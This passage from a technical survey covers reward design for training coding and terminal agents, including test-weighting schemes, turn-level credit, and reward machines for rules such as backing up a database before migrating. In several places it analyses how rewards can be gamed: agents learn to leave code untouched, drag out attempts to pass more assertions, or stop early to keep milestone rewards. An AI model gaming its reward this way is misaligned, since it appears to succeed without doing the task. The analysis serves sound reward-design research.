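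Testing after every edit gives the most detailed feedback, but repository test suites take a lot of compute to run, and code is often broken partway through a correct change. If the agent renames a function in one file and updates the callers in its next edit, every test that imports the file may fail in between. The drop in reward and the later recovery cancel when the rewards are summed, but a program that weights each edit by its own reward would penalize the first half of a correct change. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving rewards at the finest level where the feedback is trustworthy, which for a repository is probably coarser than a single edit.

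*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own test runs as checkpoints. An agent that runs tests is probably checking whether its edits work, so the repository at that moment is a reasonable candidate for a finished patch. The training program saves a snapshot of the repository and scores it with hidden tests. The results of the agent's own tests don't affect the reward. This method added 2.35 snapshots to test per attempt, but the tests ran on CPUs and required no further output from the model.

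### A repository that starts at 0.96

Suppose a repository has two bugs, with one fail-to-pass test for each, and 48 pass-to-pass tests. Before the agent does anything, 48 of the 50 tests pass, so Φ is 0.96. A patch that fixes both bugs but breaks three old tests lowers Φ to 47/50, or 0.94, so the agent would have earned more by changing nothing.

| Final repository | Fraction passing | Minus the starting value | Half the weight on each kind of test | Harmonic mean |
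|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.96 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both bugs fixed, three old tests broken | 0.94 | −0.02 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One bug fixed, nothing broken | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| No bug fixed, three old tests broken | 0.90 | −0.06 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Both bugs fixed, nothing broken | 1 | 0.04 | 1 | 1 |

Potential differences subtract the starting value, so an idle agent earns nothing. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the rows, and it has no effect in GRPO because every attempt in a group starts from the same repository. It can help an algorithm that compares rewards across tasks, since an idle agent would otherwise earn 0.96 here and perhaps 0.5 in a repository with few old tests.

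Reweighting does change the order. If the two kinds of test each get half the weight, the patch that fixes both bugs scores 0.97 and the untouched repository scores 0.50. The patch scores higher whenever the fail-to-pass tests have more than 1/17 (about 5.9%) of the total weight, but they have only 4% when all 50 tests count equally.

The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, which is twice their product divided by their sum. An idle agent scores zero. However, the score stays at zero until the agent fixes something, so breaking old tests before then doesn't lower it.

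The weights also affect whether a repair is worth attempting. Suppose the agent fixes both bugs cleanly with probability p, and otherwise fixes neither and breaks three old tests. With equal weights it earns p + 0.9(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 0.96 for leaving the code unchanged only if p is above 60%. With half the weight on each kind of test, the threshold is again 1/17. Adding a success reward of 1 to the raw fraction would lower the threshold from 60% to about 5.5%. Few agents succeed 60% of the time early in training, so the raw fraction alone discourages them from editing the code.

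### Why tests should not all count equally

Xu and colleagues describe three ways in which the raw pass rate misjudges patches.

- Multiplicity: several tests may check the same behaviour, which then counts several times.
- Progress and regression: most tests already pass at the start, so most of the reward is for not breaking anything.
- Difficulty: nearly every attempt passes most of the tests, and the few hard ones have little influence on the score.

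One of their examples of multiplicity comes from pandas, a Python library for data analysis. One patch added the deprecation warnings that the issue asked for, but got two other behaviours wrong. Another patch got those two right but left out the warnings. The suite had three tests for the warnings and one for each of the other two behaviours, so the first patch passed seven of nine tests and the second passed six.

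Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, found the difficulty problem in competitive programming. On 53% of the problems in one dataset, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed them. Subtracting the group mean during training cancels the effect of tests that every program passes, but not of tests that nearly every program passes. Suppose a suite has 50 easy tests, each passed by 95% of programs, and one hard test passed by 10%. Passing all the easy tests puts a program 2.5 tests above the average for those tests, while passing the hard test adds only 0.9.

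Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / N(ρⱼ)

where ρⱼ is the share of programs in the group that pass the test, and N(ρⱼ) is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate. The numerator favours hard tests. The denominator makes a crowd of equally easy tests share about the weight of one.

### How CodeLift groups and weights tests

CodeLift compares the pattern of results instead of the pass rate. After several attempts at an issue, the training program lists which final patches pass which tests. It puts patches with identical results into one patch group and tests with identical results into one test group. For each test group g it computes d(g), the fraction of patch groups that fail it, and divides by the total to get the weight:

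w(g) = d(g) / Σ d(h)

where the sum runs over all test groups h. A patch earns the weights of the test groups it passes. Here is the calculation for the repository with two bugs, with three attempts.

| Test group | Untouched | Both bugs fixed, three tests broken | First bug fixed | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test for the first bug | Fails | Passes | Passes | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| Test for the second bug | Fails | Passes | Fails | 2/3 | 0.50 |
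| The three broken tests | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1/3 | 0.25 |
| The other 45 tests | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 | 0 |
| Score of the patch | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | | |

The three broken tests count as one because they fail together, and the 45 tests that every patch passes get no weight. The patch that fixes both bugs now scores highest, although it had the lowest raw pass rate of the three. If five more attempts left the repository unchanged, they would join the existing patch group and the weights would stay the same. VeRPO would treat the test for the first bug and the three broken tests similarly, since two thirds of the patches pass each of them. CodeLift treats them separately because different patches pass them.

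The weights change during training. A test's weight drops to zero once every patch passes it, and rises again if a later patch fails it. Xu and colleagues call this an adaptive curriculum. Because the weights change, the same repository state can have different scores in different batches, so Φ is fixed only within one group of attempts. A test that no patch passes gets the largest weight, but it cannot separate the final patches and matters only if some intermediate snapshot passes it.

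### Credit for part of an attempt

To score a snapshot s, CodeLift reuses the weights from the final patches. Tests that agree on every final patch may disagree on a snapshot, so the snapshot earns a share of w(g) equal to the fraction of group g that it passes. Call this score S(s). The training program then cuts the attempt into slices, with a cut wherever the results on the hidden tests have changed since the previous one. Every token in slice i gets the advantage

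Aᵢ = [S(sᵢ) − S(final)] + [S(final) − b]

where sᵢ is the state at the end of the slice and b is the average final score of the other attempts at the issue.

The first bracket resembles a potential difference, but it compares the snapshot with the final patch and not with the previous snapshot. S(final) cancels, leaving

Aᵢ = S(sᵢ) − b

The default estimator credits each slice with the score of the state it ends in, minus a constant b. These credits do not telescope. In the paper's worked example, an attempt has scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 at the ends of its three slices, and b is 0.25.

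| Slice | Score at the end | Change from the previous slice | CodeLift's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.45 |

The last slice made the patch worse and still gets more credit than the first. In effect, CodeLift gives each slice the advantage that the whole attempt would have had if it had stopped there, so later slices get credit for the progress of earlier ones. A slice that makes progress can also get negative credit. If an agent needs two stages to repair a repository and the other attempts average 0.8 at the end, a first stage that raises the score from 0 to 0.5 gets −0.3, because the formula compares its intermediate score with the final scores of the other attempts.

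Still, the method handles one important case well, when the agent breaks a repair that worked. In an attempt on NumPy, a numerical library, the agent made a repair that passed all eight tests, then rewrote it and made five of them fail. CodeLift gives the repair 0.14 and the rewrite −0.52, whereas both slices would have got −0.52 if they had shared the final patch's advantage. But in an attempt on aiohttp, a networking library, the agent added a correct check, forgot to import a name it used, and then added the import. The slice with the check gets −0.86 even though the check is part of the successful patch.

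Xu and colleagues also tried GRPO's estimator, which divides only the second bracket by the group's standard deviation. In the worked example, the credits become about 1.54, 1.84 and 1.74, so the relative differences between slices are small.

Slicing may also have affected few attempts. Xu and colleagues count 1,047 intermediate slices over 210 updates, or about one per hundred attempts if each update used 512 attempts.

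### CodeLift on SWE-bench

Xu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 4,455 issues from R2E-Gym, a collection of Python repositories with executable tests. Each update used 64 issues with eight attempts each. After 200 updates, they evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified and on 266 Python issues from SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues, mostly with fixes in a single file, while the SWE-bench Pro issues more often need changes to several files. The table shows the percentage of issues that the agent solved in one try and within four tries.

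| Reward | Verified, one try | Verified, four tries | Pro, one try | Pro, four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0 | 43.5 | 12.2 | 27.0 |
| 1 if every test passes | 34.6 | 50.4 | 16.5 | 34.2 |
| Harmonic mean of the two pass rates | 34.5 | 51.6 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Harmonic mean, with slices | 35.6 | 51.6 | 19.4 | 35.8 |
| VeRPO, adapted to repositories | 34.5 | 49.4 | 19.5 | 36.6 |
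| CodeLift without slices | 35.8 | 51.4 | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| CodeLift | 38.3 | 55.8 | 20.2 | 36.8 |

On Verified, CodeLift beats the all-or-nothing reward by 3.7 points with one try (95% interval 2.1 to 5.3). That interval covers variation between issues but not between training runs, and Xu and colleagues trained each of these methods once. On Pro, the new weights account for almost all of the gain, and VeRPO's weights do nearly as well. On Verified, about two thirds of the gain comes from slicing. That is surprising if slicing affected only one attempt in a hundred, so some of that gain may be luck.

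They repeated the comparison with a stronger coding model and 1,100 issues from another collection. On Verified, the model trained with CodeLift solved 65.4% of issues within four tries, and the one trained with the all-or-nothing reward solved 63.2%. With GRPO's estimator, the figures were 65.8% and 61.4%. On Pro, CodeLift's gains with one try were between 1 and 2 points, while the all-or-nothing reward left the model roughly where it had started.

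Part of the benefit comes from groups in which no attempt succeeds. The model could learn from 48% of groups with the all-or-nothing reward and from 75% with CodeLift.

### How the raw pass rate collapsed

The table omits the raw pass rate because that run never reached 200 updates. Before training, Xu and colleagues had decided to stop any run whose validation score stayed below its starting level for 30 updates in a row. The raw pass rate run met this condition by update 50, so its score must have fallen below the starting level within about the first 20 updates. A version that gave each test a fixed weight of 1, 2 or 3 based on its difficulty also failed.

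The example with 50 tests illustrates the likely reason. When Xu and colleagues scored the same patches with both rewards, the raw pass rate penalized a typical regression 3.71 times as much as it rewarded typical progress. With CodeLift, the ratio was 1.08. Near the end of the raw pass-rate run, 58% of all positive advantage went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. The model had already collapsed by then, so this figure may partly be a result of the collapse.

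The comparison between methods supports the same conclusion. The harmonic mean, which corrects only the balance between old and new tests, prevented the collapse, while correcting for difficulty with fixed weights did not. Even so, with one try on Verified, the harmonic mean did no better than the all-or-nothing reward.

Wang and Ammanabrolu got the opposite result on SWE-Gym, with 22% for the raw fraction of tests passed and 4.2% for the all-or-nothing reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 15 epochs on 90 tasks from five projects. They used GRPO with groups of only four attempts, and few of those groups would have contained a complete success.

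The model's starting score of 4% may explain why the raw fraction didn't collapse. The scores are test-suite passing ratios, so a model that changed nothing would have scored far above 4% if most of the tests had been pass-to-pass. Either the ratio mainly covers fail-to-pass tests, or attempts without a usable patch score zero, or the figures measure something else. In the first two cases, an idle agent gets almost no reward, so it has no incentive to leave the code alone. The result is therefore compatible with CodeLift's, but it is weak evidence about suites that consist mostly of pass-to-pass tests.

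### Counting tests instead of taking a fraction

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out long tasks in a Linux terminal. Each task has a test program that reports separately on several assertions, such as whether a file has the right contents. If P assertions pass at the end, the attempt earns

r = P / 20

The agent gets this reward once, on its last token, and Yang and colleagues add no potential-based term or per-turn reward. In the terms used here, P/20 is a retained terminal potential. Rewarding each change in P during the attempt would give the same total, up to a constant for the starting state, and PPO with an accurate critic would compute the same advantages. Yang and colleagues use PPO with a critic, so they can run the tests once per attempt without changing what the agent is ultimately rewarded for.

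They chose a count over a fraction because their tasks differ in size. Passing 10 of 20 assertions usually takes more work than passing 2 of 4, but both give a fraction of 0.5. A count worth 0.05 per assertion gives 0.5 and 0.1. They designed the tasks so that each assertion represents roughly the same amount of work, but a developer can't assume this about the tests in an ordinary repository. The choice would make no difference within a GRPO group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale.

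The median task has four assertions, so solving it earns 0.2. There is no bonus for success, and the last assertion is worth no more than the first. An agent that always passes three of the four assertions earns 0.15, while one that passes all four 70% of the time and none otherwise averages 0.14. If the test program's report is missing or unreadable, a fallback rule gives a solved task 1, five times the normal reward for solving the median task.

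On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks, the model's success rate rose from 49.4% before reinforcement learning to 64.0% after 110 updates. Yang and colleagues tested a checkpoint on these tasks every ten updates, and 64.0% was the best result, so it may be slightly too high. From update 20 to update 60, the rate stayed between 55% and 57%. On a benchmark of longer tasks that gives partial credit, the average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9.

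Comparing this with their run on all-or-nothing rewards, which reached only 47.2%, does not show how much the assertion count contributed. That run used different training tasks and started from the base model, at 43.8%, and its critic had no prior training. Yang and colleagues say they have no experiment that changes only the reward.

The count can also encourage long attempts. It doesn't penalize extra turns, so an agent that can't finish a task still gains by continuing until one more assertion passes. In experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew uncontrollably, and one length penalty failed to stop it. In the 122-billion-parameter run, the average during training doubled from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off. On the benchmark, however, the final model used 94 turns per task, up from 32 before reinforcement learning.

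Such growth may have causes other than the reward. In one run, summarising an overlong transcript nearly always failed, and the average attempt grew from 22 turns to 30 because agents repeated work they had lost track of. Training data is also lost when attempts run long. Yang and colleagues started 560 attempts for each batch of 512 and cancelled the slowest, which lost any partial credit those attempts had earned.

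### Rewarding the level or the improvement

When a model writes a complete program on every turn, it is easy to compare rewarding the current pass rate with rewarding the change in it. VeRPO uses the current level. It gives each turn a reward equal to the sum of the weights of the tests its program passes, then subtracts the average over all turns in the group. It also adds an advantage for the whole attempt, which depends on whether the final program passes every test and is discounted for each turn used.

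Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ReVeal*, have a formula that can mix both. Their model writes a program, writes test cases for it, runs them and then revises the program. If rₖ is five times the fraction of hidden tests that the k-th program passes, the first program earns r₁ and each later one earns

abs × rₖ + imp × (rₖ − rₖ₋₁)

where abs and imp are settings. In their experiments, abs is 0 and imp is 1, so every program after the first earns only its improvement. These rewards are potential differences with γ = 1, if the potential before the first program is zero.

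Suppose three successive programs pass 40%, 80% and 60% of the tests. Leaving out the factor of five and weighting all tests equally gives the following rewards.

| Reward | First program | Second program | Third program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement, as in ReVeal | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Current level, as in VeRPO | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Final level only, as in T1 apart from its scale | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

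The third program undoes some of the progress, so its reward for improvement is negative, but its reward for the current level is higher than the first program's. Submitting it again unchanged would earn 0 for improvement and another 0.6 for the level. VeRPO doesn't add up the levels of different turns, so repetition can't accumulate reward in one weight. But VeRPO can still reinforce the repeated submission if 0.6 is above the group's average. Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that no credit needs to pass between turns, because each program is complete in itself. This differs from editing a repository, where each of an agent's edits builds on the ones before.

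ReVeal's improvements telescope when summed, but the weights given to turns in training do not. Each program earns reward for its own improvement and for the final pass rate, but not for later improvements. Jin and colleagues also credit the improvement to the turn that wrote the preceding test cases, since those tests may have exposed the bug. A model therefore can't benefit from writing a weak first program to leave room for improvement, because that program would lose reward and the later gain would go to other turns.

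Neither experiment isolates the choice between level and improvement. Jin and colleagues compared their full set of rewards with the final reward alone, using a 32-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. The model solved 38.0% of the problems with the full set and 37.5% with the final reward alone. The final reward included the final pass rate, and the full set also rewarded correct test cases, so even this half-point difference may not come from the improvement term.

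Wang, Liu and colleagues varied the weights and kept the level. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with up to four turns per problem and tested it on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site.

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO, 1 if the final program passes every test | 31.6% |
| Same, discounted for each turn used | 34.7% |
| Raw pass rate of each turn | 29.4% |
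| Raw pass rate and discounted final reward | 35.8% |
| VeRPO's weights for each turn | 37.6% |
| VeRPO's weights and discounted final reward | 40.4% |

On competition problems, as in repositories, the raw pass rate alone did worse than a reward only for success, but this time the model still learned. These problems start from an empty program, so an agent can't collect reward from old tests by doing nothing. Adding the final reward raised the raw pass rate's result by 6.4 points, and changing the weights raised it by 8.2.

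## Reward machines for milestones that depend on history

A test suite scores the repository's current state, regardless of how the agent reached it. But an operator may also care about the order of the agent's actions. Suppose the operator of the web service adds two rules: the agent must back up the database before migrating it, and it must run the tests after its last edit.

The final state of the service doesn't show whether an agent followed these rules. Suppose one agent backs up the database, migrates it, and then deletes the backup because it contains customer data, while another migrates the database without a backup. Both leave the environment in the same state unless a log or timestamp records the difference. If both then submit their work, they have the same state, action and next state, so any Markov reward R(s, a, s′) is the same for both. Rewarding only the agent that made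 a backup therefore requires a non-Markovian reward.

For the backup, the developer could get around this by checking for the file when the agent runs the migration, provided the agent stored it somewhere the check covers. The developer can't pick a similar moment to check the rule about tests, because nobody knows which edit is the last until the agent submits.

### The formal definition

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced reward machines for rewards of this kind. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, revised the definition. The simple version, which outputs plain numbers, has these parts:

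- P is a finite set of propositions, statements that are true or false at each step, such as "a backup finished".
- The labelling function L(s, a, s′) returns the label σ of a step, which is the set of propositions that are true at that step.
- U is a finite set of machine states, one of which, u₀, is the initial state.
- F is a set of terminal states. The episode ends when the machine reaches one.
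- The transition function δᵤ(u, σ) gives the next machine state.
- The reward function δᵣ(u, σ) gives the reward for the step.

After each command, the training program computes the label, looks up the reward and moves the machine to its next state. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function of s, a and s′, so the reward can also depend on details that no proposition covers, for example to penalize some commands more than others.

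Alechina and Logan's *Lecture 2* divides the terminal states into accepting states, which mean success, and rejecting states, which mean the agent broke a rule. In what they call a task-completion machine, the agent gets a positive reward for reaching an accepting state, a negative reward for reaching a rejecting state, and zero at every other step.

### A machine for the backup rule

Three propositions are enough for the backup rule:

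- b: a backup of the database finished during this step.
- m: the migration finished during this step.
- d: the agent submitted its work during this step, and the health page responds.

The table gives the whole machine.

| Machine state | What it means | Label of the step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | No backup yet | Contains m | Reject | −1 |
| u₀ | | Contains b but not m | u₁ | 0 |
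| u₀ | | Contains neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ | Backup made, not yet migrated | Contains m | u₂ | 0 |
| u₁ | | Doesn't contain m | u₁ | 0 |
| u₂ | Migrated after a backup | Contains d | Accept | 1 |
| u₂ | | Doesn't contain d | u₂ | 0 |

A single shell command can both back up and migrate the database. The label is then {b, m}, which doesn't show which came first because a label is a set. The table treats this label as a violation. A more lenient developer could have the labelling function inspect the command to find the order, since the action is one of its inputs.

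Here is the machine's response to one correct and one incorrect attempt.

| Step | Correct attempt | Label | State after | Reward | Incorrect attempt | Label | State after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects the configuration | { } | u₀ | 0 | Corrects the configuration | { } | u₀ | 0 |
| 2 | Backs up the database | {b} | u₁ | 0 | Migrates the database | {m} | Reject | −1 |
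| 3 | Migrates the database | {m} | u₂ | 0 | (The episode is over) | | | |
| 4 | Fixes the code | { } | u₂ | 0 | | | | |
| 5 | Deletes the backup | { } | u₂ | 0 | | | | |
| 6 | Submits a working service | {d} | Accept | 1 | | | | |

The machine still accepts a run in which the agent makes a backup, deletes it and then migrates. To prevent this, the developer needs to add a fourth proposition, which is true when the agent deletes the backup, and a transition on it from u₁ back to u₀. Deleting the backup in u₂ remains harmless.

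The rule about tests needs only two non-terminal states, "tested" and "untested". Any edit leads to "untested", a full test run leads to "tested", and submitting earns the reward only from "tested". The machine doesn't have to identify the last edit, because each new edit puts it back in "untested". To enforce both rules, the training program can run the two machines side by side. The combination is itself a machine whose states are pairs, here 3 × 2 = 6 non-terminal ones.

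### Why the machine state makes the reward Markov again

The reward depends on the past only through the machine state, so it becomes Markov if the state of the task is the pair (s, u), where s is the environment state and u the machine state. Suppose the agent takes action a in (s, u). The environment moves to s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), which doesn't depend on anything earlier. The next machine state and the reward are then

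u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′))

r = δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

Both formulas use only the current pair, the action and the next environment state. Once (s, u) and the action are known, more information about the past therefore can't improve a prediction of the next pair or the next reward, which is the Markov property. The careful agent submits from (s, u₂), while the machine has already rejected the careless one, so they no longer count as being in the same state.

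Toro Icarte and colleagues conclude that any reinforcement-learning algorithm can learn on these pairs and keeps whatever convergence guarantee it had. But the guarantee applies to policies that see both parts of the pair. If an agent without memory stores its backup on another server and sees only the unmigrated database, it can't tell whether it has made the backup, so it can't know whether it may migrate. A potential function can also depend on u.

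### What a finite machine can express

A reward machine can distinguish histories by any finite set of patterns that regular expressions can describe, including sequences, alternatives, loops and prohibitions. A machine with one state can express any Markov reward under the general version of the definition.

A finite reward machine can't count without limit. Suppose the agent must delete exactly as many backups as it made. A machine with n states must be in the same state after i backups as after j backups, for some two different numbers i and j between 0 and n. From then on, it can't distinguish the two histories, although i deletions are correct after i backups and wrong after j. If the agent is limited to 40 tool calls, the number of backups is bounded, so a large enough machine would work. It may be simpler to check whether the backup folder is empty, since the environment state already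 records which backups remain. Alechina and Logan describe machines extended with a stack or counters. With two counters, such a machine can encode any problem that a Turing machine can.

Developers don't have to write the transition table by hand. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, the backup rule is

¬m U (b ∧ ¬m)

which means "no migration until a step with a backup and no migration". Existing tools turn such formulas into automata. In the worst case, though, the size of the machine is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

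### Reusing one experience for every machine state

Q-learning estimates Q, the best return still available after each action. On pairs, it keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) and after every step moves it part of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′)

or towards r alone if the episode has ended. This ignores the fact that the developer has the whole machine and can look up what it would have done in any other state.

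Toro Icarte and colleagues used this fact in their 2018 method, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. If the web-service agent migrates the database in state u₀, without a backup, the training program can use that one command to update three Q-functions.

| Machine state | Next state | Reward | Value that Q moves towards |
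|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (the real one) | Reject | −1 | −1 |
| u₁ | u₂ | 0 | γ × best value in u₂ |
| u₂ | u₂ | 0 | γ × best value in u₂ |

From one mistake, the agent learns not to migrate without a backup, and also what the migration command achieves once a backup exists.

The imagined experiences are as valid as the real one because the environment responds to a command in the same way whatever state the reward machine is in. Each experience therefore has the right probability, and the usual proof that Q-learning converges still applies, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and stores the values in a table. Convergence is no longer guaranteed when a neural network estimates the values.

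The 2020 paper adds a variant called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). CRM keeps a single Q-function with u as an input and adds the imagined experiences to the stored data the algorithm learns from. CRM and QRM are identical when the Q-values are kept in tables. With neural networks, CRM is easier to implement, but in one test it needed a much larger network to match QRM.

### Experiments with reward machines

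In 2018, Toro Icarte and colleagues tested QRM in a small grid-world office, where an agent fetches coffee and mail without stepping on decorations. QRM quickly learned optimal policies for all four tasks, while ordinary Q-learning on pairs hadn't found them after 50,000 steps. In 2020, they found the same advantage for CRM in 60 runs on the office tasks and on ten crafting tasks in a game like Minecraft. They published these results as learning curves, without final scores.

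In one task, a simulated robot with six joints had 1,000 steps to run back and forth between two points, with a reward for each lap. Averaged over 20 runs, the robot completed nine laps with CRM and about six with a hierarchical method, which learns a separate policy for each transition of the machine. Each of those policies was trained only to trigger its own transition, so the robot ran to the next point at full speed and overshot it. With CRM, it learned to brake in time. The same learning algorithm without either method was no better than random after 30 million steps.

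CRM did worse on a second task, in which the robot had to pass a row of points and got its main reward only at the last one. The hierarchical method reached the end in under 90 steps, while CRM was unreliable and took about 120 steps in some runs. Imagined experiences add rewards only if the event that just happened would have earned something in another machine state. Here only the last point earned anything, and the robot couldn't get there without passing the others. Many long agent tasks have this structure. For example, if the health page can't respond until everything else works, no failed attempt contains a success that another machine state could have rewarded.

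CRM also needs more computation. With tables, it took 11.9 seconds instead of 2.5 on one office task, and 49 minutes instead of 1.3 on the ten crafting tasks together, because it updated every state of every task's machine after each step.

### What carries over to language models

A reward machine is a small program that runs alongside the environment, and PPO or GRPO can use its output like any other reward. Alechina and Logan suggest a penalty of −∞ for breaking a rule, but the penalty needs to be finite because GRPO subtracts the group mean, and a single infinite penalty would make that mean infinite.

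Even a penalty of −1 can have a side effect in GRPO. Suppose that, in a group of four attempts, one migrates the database without a backup and the other three achieve nothing. The rewards are −1, 0, 0 and 0, so the attempt that skipped the backup gets an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others gets 0.58. The model learns to avoid the violation, but also to repeat the attempts that achieved nothing. Early in training, when successes are rare, this could teach it to avoid changing the database at all.

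QRM and CRM don't carry over directly to language agents, because they depend on off-policy value learning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), reinforcement learning for these agents mainly uses on-policy policy gradients, which learn from the current model's own attempts, and GRPO is becoming the standard. GRPO has no Q-function for QRM or CRM to update.

Adding a reward machine to a tool-calling agent wouldn't be enough to let a program reuse the agent's experience in other machine states. In a grid world, the agent can be on the same square with or without the coffee, so a program can change the machine state and keep everything else. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) defines the state of a tool-calling agent as a sequence of tokens, which is natural for a model that reads its own transcript. That transcript normally shows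 whether the agent made a backup, for example. To place the same command in another machine state, the program would have to rewrite the transcript, and the model might then have chosen a different command.

The developer can also show the machine state to the agent, for instance by adding "backup made, migration allowed" to the transcript. The agent could work out the state from its earlier commands, but Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, found that reward alone often doesn't teach an agent to track such a state. Allchin trained small recurrent networks to steer hidden automata into accepting states, then tested whether a simple classifier could read the automaton's state from the network's activations. The networks had enough capacity to represent the states, but for 86 of 103 permutation automata, training didn't produce a usable representation.

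In a permutation automaton, no event leads from two different states to the same one, so the agent can never safely forget anything. One example is a machine that tracks whether the number of events so far is odd or even. The machines for backups and tests are easier in this respect, because an edit leads to "untested" from either state. Allchin also extracted seven automata from real process logs, such as loan applications and billing, and the networks learned all of them. However, 20 of 50 random automata that weren't permutation automata also failed the test.

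A preliminary test with language models suggests the same. Allchin fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to track counters without writing out their reasoning. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier recovered the state with a score of 0.48 to 0.62 after 8 steps, but only 0.13 to 0.25 after 24. A line of text in the transcript is an easy precaution on long tasks, but if the model learns to rely on it, the operator has to keep running the machine and its labelling function after training.

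### Machines written by foundation models

Writing a machine and its labelling function for each of thousands of tasks would take a lot of expert work. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses a foundation model instead. Given a description and a picture of the task, GPT-4o writes the machine, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model criticises the draft over several rounds, and a person can step in. The agent receives its observation and a numerical encoding of the current state's instruction.

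Agents trained with these machines solved three difficult MiniGrid tasks on which the alternatives made no progress. In a 3D game similar to Minecraft, PPO with a generated machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while PPO without it made almost no progress. This shows that the rewards can work with policy gradients, although each result comes from only three random seeds.

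Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained one agent on up to ten tasks at once. The agent did well only when it received both the machine's rewards and the encoded instructions. With only the rewards, it struggled because it couldn't identify the active subgoal. A language model can consult its transcript, so its performance would probably suffer less without the instructions.

Several open models wrote reward machines for 1,000 tasks, and another language model judged whether the results were correct. Larger models produced correct machines and code more often. This is fairly weak evidence, because the judge can make mistakes and belonged to the same model family as one of the best generators.

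The human corrections are more informative. In one MiniGrid task, the reward machine GPT-4o generated didn't account for the agent dropping a key after picking it up, the same kind of mistake as ignoring a deleted backup. After a person pointed this out, the model added a transition back to the earlier state with a reward of −0.1, cancelling the 0.1 for picking up the key. In another task, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. In robot tasks, the transitions were right but the reward values were wrong, and the robot learned to grasp an object without moving it to its destination.

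Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their reward machines preserve the optimal policy if no loop earns a positive total reward and the final reward exceeds everything an agent can collect without finishing. These conditions aren't sufficient when outcomes are uncertain. As with the server rebuild, an agent may stop to keep its milestone rewards instead of taking a risk that is its only chance of success.

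Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) test generated machines more strictly in *RM-VLM*. A language model writes the propositions and the machine, and a vision-language model serves as the labelling function, identifying which propositions hold in an image. Because those labels can be wrong, the method tracks a probability for each machine state. They compare the generated machines with expert-written ones for 12 tasks, such as visiting coloured objects in a certain order. They count two machines as equivalent if both accept the same shortest successful sequences of up to 15 labels.

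| What the language model did | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|
| Wrote one machine per subtask, using the experts' propositions | 120 of 120 |
| Wrote the whole machine at once, using the experts' propositions | 87 of 120 |
| Wrote its own propositions, then one machine per subtask | 114 of 120 |

The one-step method failed mostly on tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as opening both a drawer and a window. In the six failures with the model's own propositions, the machines were malformed. For example, some had two possible next states for the same label.

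Parac and colleagues then trained agents using the experts' machines, so the results don't measure how well agents learn from generated ones. They do show that tracking history helps. For the task "pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball", agents succeeded in 93% of attempts with the machine, compared with 44% for the best alternative, in which the vision-language model judged whether the whole task was complete.

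A developer can test the backup machine in a similar way. Three propositions allow eight labels per step, so a program could compare the machine with a direct statement of the rule on all 32,768 sequences of five labels. This test would still miss the problem with the deleted backup, because none of the three propositions covers deletion.

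## Potentials on the states of a reward machine

The backup machine gives a reward only at the end, either 1 for submitting a working service or −1 for migrating without a backup. An agent that makes the backup, migrates the database and then runs out of tool calls earns 0, the same as an agent that did nothing. The machine state shows how far each agent got, so the developer can give partial credit by assigning a value to each state.

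The examples below use a slightly longer machine, in which the tests must also pass before the agent submits.

| State | What it means | Event that leads to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| u₀ | No backup | The backup finishes |
| u₁ | Backup made, not yet migrated | The migration finishes |
| u₂ | Migrated after a backup | The tests pass |
| u₃ | Tests pass too | The agent submits a working service (Accept) |

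Migrating in u₀ leads to Reject. Deleting the backup in u₁ leads back to u₀.

### A fixed reward for each forward edge

The simplest way to give partial credit is to add a fixed reward whenever the machine moves forward. *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) uses such a scheme as a baseline. The agent gets 5 for each valid transition and 10 at the end, and loses 1 for attempting a subgoal out of order and 0.1 for every step. These values are from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 1 for a valid transition. The paper's own method uses the automaton only to rank attempts and learns a reward function from the rankings, partly because hand-picked numbers can cause unintended behaviour.

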